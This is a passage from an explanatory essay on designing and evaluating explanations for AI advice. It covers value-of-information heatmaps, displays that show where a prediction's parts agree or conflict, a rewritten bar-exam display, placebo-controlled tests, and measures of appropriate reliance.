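Most heatmaps mark the parts of an image that influenced the model's advice, and many of those may be obvious to the user. A radiologist doesn't need help to see a large white patch in the middle of a lung. Marking the faint shadow behind the heart that radiologists often overlook would be more useful.

The value-of-information method can measure the difference. Guo and colleagues take the decisions that people make without an explanation and calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do if she had the explanation as well:

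$$R_{A^H \cup Z} - R_{A^H}$$

Here $A^H$ stands for people's unaided decisions and $Z$ for the explanation. In the hotel-review experiment, heatmaps and similar examples supplied 26% to 39% of the information that people failed to use. A designer can compare explanations this way after asking a small group of users to decide without them, then choose the one that adds most to what those users already get right.

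*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, which builds the same idea into the explanation itself. Ordinary SHAP divides credit for the model's prediction among the input features, while ILIV-SHAP uses the same averaging to divide the value that the prediction adds to the human's own decision. This value is the payoff an ideal decision-maker would expect when using both the prediction and the human decision, minus the payoff she would expect when using the human decision alone. The large white patch would get little credit if radiologists' decisions already reflected it.

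In the paper's experiment, people who saw ILIV-SHAP with the AI's predictions reduced their errors more than people who saw ordinary SHAP. This result is encouraging, but it concerns overall error, which can also fall when people simply follow a good model more often.

The method also depends on records of what users decide without help, and it describes those users only on average. A trainee may miss things that the experienced radiologists in the records all noticed. She may also take an unmarked area to be unimportant when it is only obvious, because people are used to heatmaps that show what the model relied on. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that highlight a few features of a case without making a prediction, and it treats how people interpret the choice of features as a central issue. A caption such as "Areas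 that radiologists often miss" would reduce the risk of misreading.

### Breaking advice into its parts

Some systems combine several assessments into one recommendation. A used-car valuation, for example, might combine one assessment based on photographs with another based on a list of specifications. If the user could see both, she might trust the recommendation when they agreed and look more closely when they didn't.

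*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the used-car experiment, predicted this too. Of its 240 participants, some saw only the combined advice on each car's price, and others also saw the separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right.

When the assessments visibly agreed, participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. Visible disagreement didn't change their decisions.

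The researchers conclude that people take agreement as proof and ignore disagreement. The evidence supports the claim about agreement well, but the mistake was reasonable. If two mechanics independently give the same diagnosis, you should usually be more confident in it, and participants had no way of knowing that this AI was different. The claim about disagreement is less fair to them, because disagreement carried no information either and ignoring it was right. The experiment didn't test whether people would also ignore disagreement in a system where it did indicate an error.

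The paper cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. In another experiment it cites, a second AI that disagreed with the first made people rely less on the first, whether the first was right or wrong.

A designer should therefore begin by measuring how often the advice is right when its parts agree and when they disagree. If there is no difference, the display should leave the parts out. If there is a difference, the researchers suggest showing the parts only when they conflict and stating what the conflict means for reliability. "The photographs suggest a lower price than the specifications. In cases like this the valuation has been right 55% of the time" gives the buyer more to act on than two prices side by side. (The percentage is invented.)

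### When the explanation exposes an improper reason

Sometimes an explanation shows that the model used something it shouldn't have, such as a patient's age-thinned bones or a candidate's gender. Few explanations are more relevant, yet people often misread them. In Sarah Jabbour's experiment, for example, heatmaps showed this kind of error, but the hospital clinicians mostly failed to use the warning.

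People can also notice an improper reason and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to guess occupations from short biographies, with advice from an AI and the words behind that advice highlighted. When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job but obviously associated with gender, people overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, people followed the AI in ways that reinforced its stereotyped mistakes. The highlights did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones in either case.

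The participants seem to have judged whether the model was right about a particular person by whether they thought it reasoned properly. But a model that relies on the word "she" may still correctly identify a nurse, and one that highlights "taught", "students" and "research" can still mistake a professor for a schoolteacher. The Chicago example from the hotel reviews also shows that a word that looks improper to most readers can be a good clue.

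A user has good grounds to reject even accurate advice if it rests on an improper reason. A court, for example, might refuse to consider an accurate risk score because it depends on race. But the user needs to know whether she is being asked to judge the advice's accuracy or the propriety of its reasons, because the same highlighted factor can lead to different actions.

Users shouldn't have to find a fault that software can detect. A pneumonia system can calculate how much of its heatmap lies outside the lungs. If tests have shown that scores are unreliable when this share is large, the system could withhold those scores and prompt the doctor to read the X-ray without them. The hospital should also report the fault to the developer, since rejecting one bad score doesn't repair the model.

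### The bar-exam display, rewritten

The display in the bar-exam experiment contained only true information, yet it led people to follow a model that predicted that every Black man would fail. Suppose an official must predict, as the participants did, whether each candidate will pass, but can also refer the model to an auditor. The table shows what a designer could do with each item in the display.

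| Item | What to do | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate's grades and class rank | Keep, but away from the prediction | Will this candidate pass? |
| Histograms of the candidate's scores | Move next to the grades and mark as not used by the model | Will this candidate pass? |
| The university behind the model and the size of its dataset | Move to the record | Should an institution buy or approve the model? |
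| The description "AI system" | Cut | None |
| The information the model uses | Add | Should I follow this prediction? |
| Accuracy of 93.7% | Keep, beside the 94.8% from passing everyone | Should anyone use the model? |
| How often its predictions of failure are right | Add | Should I follow this prediction? |
| Real results of similar candidates | Keep, with the model's prediction for each | Should I follow this prediction? |
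| Error rates by race and gender | Add a warning to the screen and put the full figures in the record | Should I refer the model? |
| A button for referring the model | Add | Should I refer the model? |

The button is there because a warning about discrimination is of limited use to an official who can only type "pass" or "fail". Giving her another action makes the warning more useful, just as being able to ask a colleague made the note "taken in bed" more useful to the doctor.

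When the model predicts that a candidate will fail, users find it especially useful to know how accurate its predictions of failure are, because most of them were wrong.

For such a candidate, the new screen might read: "The model predicts that this candidate will fail. It used only his race and gender. Most of the candidates it predicted would fail actually passed. Predicting that everyone will pass would be more accurate." The official would be foolish to follow this advice, and would probably press the button. Ideally, whoever was responsible for approving the model would have compared it with the 94.8% and rejected it, so she would never see the screen.

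Nobody has tested this version on users, and the original model was so crude that a plain description is enough to discredit it. A more realistic unfair model might use postcodes and schools instead of race. Its inputs would then look innocent, and it might well be more accurate than passing everyone. The error rates for each group would be the best remaining clue. An official assessing one candidate can't work those out, so whoever approves the model has to calculate them from thousands of candidates' records.

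## Testing an explanation against a placebo

A designer has to try the rewritten bar-exam display on officials to know whether it would help them. If people who see the explanation act differently from people who see only the advice, the difference may have little to do with the explanation's content, because random heatmaps and explanations swapped between cases can also change what people do. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients often feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. Researchers usually solve it by giving some patients a placebo, and the same method works for explanations.

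### The protocol

The first step is to specify the decision and the payoff. If missing a case of pneumonia is five times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the scoring and any bonus participants earn should reflect that. Paying the same amount for every right answer makes sense only when all mistakes are equally bad. The designer should also write down the main measure and the smallest difference worth caring about before collecting data.

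The next step is to assign users at random to four groups, or arms.

| Arm | What users see | What comparing it with the arm above reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | The case | |
| Advice alone | The case and the advice | The effect of the advice |
| Placebo | The same, with a worthless explanation | The effect of having an explanation at all |
| Real explanation | The same, with the real explanation | The effect of its content |

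The difference between the last arm and the second is what Guo and colleagues call the behavioral value of the explanation. Each participant should be in only one arm, because someone who has seen through a placebo may distrust a real explanation shown later.

The placebo should match the real explanation in length and look. One way is to swap explanations between cases that received the same advice. For example, a patient with a high pneumonia score gets the heatmap of another patient with a high score. The heatmap looks normal, but the position of the colour is unrelated to the first patient.

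Swapping works less well for text. If a swapped paragraph mentions a fever that the patient doesn't have, the doctor may notice and trust the advice less. The real explanation would then look good only because the placebo contained an obvious error. A general description of the system, cut to the same length, is safer, as long as it contains no promises about the result. The designer can run a small pilot to check that people find the placebo about as plausible as the real explanation. The test should use past cases, since nobody should treat a current patient using a placebo explanation, and the researchers should tell participants about the placebo afterwards.

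The test also needs enough wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used an AI that judged 86% of hotel reviews correctly. Sixteen reviews chosen at random would have included about two mistakes, but the study gave each participant eight reviews that the AI had judged correctly and eight that it had misjudged. These were the AI's own mistakes, which are better than invented ones because their explanations look like those that users will see.

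The drawback is that people may adapt to an AI that is wrong so often. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people quickly overrely on very accurate automation and underrely on less accurate automation. Schemmer's participants received no feedback during the main task, which made the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

Finally, participants should answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Without the first answer, we can't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI was persuaded by it or already held that view. People in the no-advice arm should answer twice as well, because a second look may improve their answers by itself.

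Asking for a first answer could affect the second, since people may stick to what they have already said. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that many real decisions don't begin with an independent human judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a somewhat reassuring experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, who asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and those who saw it from the start. If users of the finished system will see the advice immediately, it is still worth testing some participants that way.

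### What a placebo does to accuracy

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and people without advice are right in 65. People who see the advice without an explanation follow it in 70% of the cases where it is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. They are right in 56 cases by following the AI and in 10 by overriding it.

| Arm | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Gap | Correct decisions |
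|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | | | | 65 |
| Advice alone | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 56 + 10 = 66 |
| Placebo | 85% | 65% | 20 points | 68 + 7 = 75 |
| Useful explanation | 85% | 40% | 45 points | 68 + 12 = 80 |

The useful explanation leads to 14 extra correct decisions, but the placebo leads to nine, so only five can be attributed to the explanation's content. Without the placebo, all 14 would seem to come from the content.

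The placebo produces its nine extra correct decisions without helping anyone tell right advice from wrong. To see why, let $q$ be the AI's accuracy, $f_R$ the rate at which people follow right advice and $f_W$ the rate at which they follow wrong advice. On a yes/no question, anyone who overrides wrong advice is right, so

$$\text{accuracy} = q f_R + (1-q)(1-f_W)$$

If both rates rise by the same amount, $d$, the first term gains $qd$ and the second loses $(1-q)d$. The change in accuracy is

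$$qd - (1-q)d = d(2q-1)$$

In the example, $d$ is 0.15 and $q$ is 0.8, so the gain is 0.09, or nine more correct decisions in a hundred. If the AI were right in only 30% of cases, the same placebo would reduce correct decisions from 56 in a hundred with advice alone (21 + 35) to 50 (25.5 + 24.5).

When the AI is right exactly half the time, overall accuracy stays the same if people's rates of following right and wrong advice change by the same amount. A rise in accuracy is therefore better evidence that people have become more selective. This is another advantage of showing people as many wrong outputs as right ones, as Schemmer and colleagues did.

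The rule assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If following right advice gains $g$ compared with overriding it, and following wrong advice loses $l$, an equal shift changes the average payoff by $d[qg - (1-q)l]$. When $l$ is four times $g$ and the AI is right 80% of the time, this change is zero, so the placebo's nine extra correct decisions don't raise the average payoff.

Beating the placebo on accuracy isn't enough, because a real explanation may simply be more persuasive. Suppose a slick paragraph leads people to follow 95% of right advice and 75% of wrong advice. They make 81 correct decisions, 76 by following right advice and 5 by rejecting wrong advice. That is one more than with the useful explanation, although the gap is still 20 points. If the designer only wants people to follow the AI more often, it would be more honest to tell them how accurate the AI is.

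The useful explanation also gets people only to 80, which they could reach by accepting every AI recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone, so this explanation would fail their test. It may still be the best choice when a person has to make the decision.

### Choosing a measure

The simplest measures are the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice. The designer should report both, because the overall rate of agreement reveals little. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it in seven. If she follows it in the seven where it is right, she gets all ten cases right. If she overrides three pieces of right advice and follows all the wrong advice, she gets four right. They also show that she can't beat an AI with accuracy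 $q$ unless she follows it in more than $2q-1$ of cases, which is 40% here. Below that, she rejects so much right advice that rejecting all the wrong advice can't make up for it.

The designer should also test directly whether the gap between following right and wrong advice has changed. In the used-car experiment, explanations had a clear effect only when the advice was right, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that their effects on following right and wrong advice did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). A rise may be significant only for right advice simply because there was more right advice to measure.

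The rate at which people follow AI advice includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases and use two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people accept correct advice after starting with a wrong answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep a correct answer when the AI gives wrong advice.

Suppose that people in the example start with the right answer in 52 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and 13 of the 20 where it is wrong, and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. The AI could then correct them in 28 cases and mislead them in 13. With advice alone, people accept 4 of the 28 corrections and keep 10 of the 13 right answers. With the placebo, they accept 16 corrections and keep 7 right answers. The placebo makes people more likely to accept both good and bad corrections, which the constant gap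 of 20 points doesn't show.

Schemmer and colleagues predicted that explanations would increase relative AI reliance in their experiment, but they did not predict whether relative self-reliance would rise or fall. An explanation might expose a mistake in the advice, or it might only make the AI look competent.

Guo and colleagues object to calling every acceptance of wrong advice overreliance. In the example, people given advice alone follow half of the AI's wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. But they also make fewer correct decisions than the AI does, which suggests that they should follow it more. Guo and colleagues therefore measure how often people side with the AI when their first answer differs from its answer. They compare this *reliance level* with that of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers. People overrely if their level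 is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrely if it is lower.

In the example, the AI is right in 28 of the 41 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who could tell which 28 would side with the AI in 68% of disagreements and make 93 correct decisions. In the other seven cases, the person and the AI are both wrong. This ideal is an upper limit, because nobody could sort every disagreement correctly in practice. People with the placebo side with the AI in 22 disagreements, or 54%, so by this definition they underrely.

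The framework also splits people's losses in two. If the ideal decision-maker had to side with the AI exactly 22 times, she would make 87 correct decisions, six fewer than she would without that constraint. Those six are the *reliance loss*, which comes from siding with the AI too rarely or too often. People with the placebo make 75 correct decisions. The further 12 they lose are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from siding with the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by how much the ideal decision-maker could gain over the better of the person and the AI, but the counts are easier to read.

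The split can change what a designer should do next. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed answers to law-school admission questions from Gagan Bansal's experiment, they found that people had sided with the AI too often, as the original researchers suspected, but that this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from siding with the AI in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust it less would not have helped much. In the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

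Schoeffer and colleagues mention that researchers have also studied the detection of AI errors with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Imagine that each piece of advice gives the user a feeling of how credible it is, and that she follows it if the feeling is strong enough. *Sensitivity* is the distance between her average feelings about right and wrong advice, in standard deviations:

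$$\text{sensitivity} = z(f_R) - z(f_W)$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(85\%)$ is about 1.04. If an explanation only makes the user less demanding, sensitivity stays the same.

| Measure | Advice alone | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between following rates | 20 points | 20 points | 45 points |
| Relative AI reliance | 14% | 57% | 57% |
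| Relative self-reliance | 77% | 54% | 92% |
| Reliance loss (decisions) | 21 | 6 | 11 |
| Discrimination loss (decisions) | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.29 |

The placebo leaves the gap unchanged, doubles the discrimination loss and raises sensitivity. People with the placebo followed 85% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice. If they had only become less demanding, they would have followed about 70% of wrong advice, so 65% counts as a slight improvement in sensitivity.

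Each of these calculations is correct under a different definition of what it means for someone's judgement to stay the same. But a researcher who could choose among them after seeing the results could report that the placebo had no effect on people's judgement, damaged it or improved it, so the designer has to choose the measure beforehand. I would use the payoff at the AI's real accuracy to decide whether an explanation is worth having, and the gap to check that it does more than persuade. The useful explanation does better than the placebo on every measure except relative AI reliance, where they tie, and reliance loss, where it does worse because people side with the AI less often.

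### Revealing the explanation last

The four arms compare different people. In another design, the same person sees the advice first and the explanation afterwards, which makes it easier to tell what caused each change of mind. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 27 master's students, who solved puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students chose among eight possible panels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both the choice and the rating after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap made by covering parts of the puzzle and recording how much the AI's score changed.

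| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation increased only their confidence. Researchers who compared only people working alone with people who saw the whole display would have found both increases, and might have credited the explanation with the gain in accuracy.

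The explanations also did not help when the AI was wrong, which is when students most needed them. Students were right 33.7% of the time in these cases, both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The difference between these changes was not significant, and the experiment had too few students to rule out a modest benefit.

Cohen and colleagues ended each block of up to eight puzzles once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times. Those disagreements are the cases in which advice can change a decision, and the stopping rule let the researchers collect them without tiring the students.

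The design always presents the explanation last, which is a weakness because students have already answered the same puzzle twice and may not want to think about it again. Their confidence might also have risen after any third look. The design would be stronger if half of the participants saw a placebo, a worthless explanation, at the final stage. We could then subtract the effects of a third look and some extra text from the effect of the real explanation.

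The same researchers gave 80 other students law-school admission questions and AI answers, 60% of which were right. These students saw everything at once. With the AI's answer alone, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and found the correct solution in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With explanations by a language model, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%.

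This study had no placebo either, but a shift in reliance would have raised the first figure and lowered the second. Both rose, so the content very probably helped. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The study also used only ten questions, and another set might have given a different result.

### How tests mislead

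Trust ratings are easy to collect, and researchers often use them in place of measures of behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it in the fact-checking experiment where they could open source documents. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A rating of the whole system also can't show whether someone follows it in the right cases. People who saw bogus explanations of Eurovision predictions reported more trust in the AI but followed it less.

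A *proxy task* is an easier task that researchers use in place of the real decision, often guessing what the AI will predict. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that results on a proxy task did not predict how well people made real decisions with an AI's help, and they warned that proxy tasks and subjective ratings can both mislead. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, the people who were best at guessing the model's prices were also more likely to accept an absurd one. For an auditor who has to work out what a model does, however, guessing its predictions may be close to the real task, which is another reason to specify the decision first.

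Language models are a cheap substitute for users, but they read every word and don't get bored. Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgments from two models, each set up to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so more judgments of the same forecasts would not have shown how readers differ. They cite research in which language models matched people's conclusions about broad qualities of explanations but were worse at checking numbers, which a user of a forecast may well need to do. A model can still be useful in a pilot, for example to test whether real and swapped explanations can be told apart at all.

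Members of the public are another common substitute. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used lay people or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven used a simulated AI. Lay participants are fine for testing a tool that the public will use. For a medical tool, they could make a useful explanation look useless because they can't judge its reasons, or make a placebo look effective because they can't tell it's a placebo. A test with 30 doctors who each read many X-rays would be more informative than one with 300 lay people.

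The last common problem is having too few cases with wrong advice. Suppose that each arm has 50 people, and each person sees 20 cases, four with wrong advice. The difference between the gap in the placebo arm and the gap in the real arm would then have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. This study could detect the 25-point difference in the example, but not a 5-point difference. If half of the advice were wrong, the margin would shrink to about 7 points with the same number of participants. In practice, both margins would be wider, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

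Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem in another experiment with the pattern puzzles, in which each arm had 20 people and each person saw four AI errors. Participants corrected 16.2% of the errors when given written explanations and 37.5% when given probabilities for each possible answer. That difference would be important if real, but the overall comparison between the arms was not significant (p = 0.055).

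A result like this doesn't show that the arms are the same. To claim that, the designer has to say in advance how small an effect would count as none. Lukassen and colleagues chose a range equivalent to about five percentage points of accuracy in either direction. They would have accepted that an explanation made no practical difference if at least 95% of the estimated probability fell inside that range. When they compared forecasts with full explanations to forecasts with almost no supporting information, only 34.8% fell inside it. The explanations had not measurably helped, but the researchers couldn't rule out a benefit or harm of more than about five points.

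If the test included more wrong advice than users will meet in practice, its overall accuracy figure will be misleading too. The designer can correct it by putting the measured following rates into the accuracy formula with the AI's real value of $q$. This assumes that people would follow advice at the same rates if the AI were right more often, but they may not.

### What to do with the results

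The table assumes that the designer has chosen the measures and the smallest difference that matters. "Lower" and "higher" mean lower or higher by more than that difference.

| Result for the real explanation | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People follow less wrong advice than in both the placebo and advice-alone arms, and no less right advice | The content helps them choose when to follow | Ship, and keep checking how people handle the AI's errors |
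| People follow more right and wrong advice than with advice alone, but no more than with the placebo | Any explanation would have done the same | Cut, and state the AI's accuracy if people follow it too rarely |
| People follow more right and wrong advice than with the placebo, and the gap is no wider | The content persuades without informing | Rewrite, using content that looks different when the advice is wrong |
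| People follow less right and wrong advice than with advice alone, and the gap is no wider | The content causes general doubt | Rewrite, so that it says when the doubt applies |
| People follow more wrong advice than with advice alone, and no more right advice | The content hides errors | Cut |
| People do better than with the placebo but no better than with advice alone | The placebo may have put people off | Retest with a more plausible placebo |
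| The results match those for advice alone, with narrow margins of error | People don't use the content, or already know it | Cut, or move it to the record |
| The margins are too wide to exclude a difference that matters | The test was too small or had too few errors | Retest with more wrong advice or more people |
| Trust or confidence rises and decisions don't improve | People feel better informed than they are | Rewrite or cut, however much they like it |
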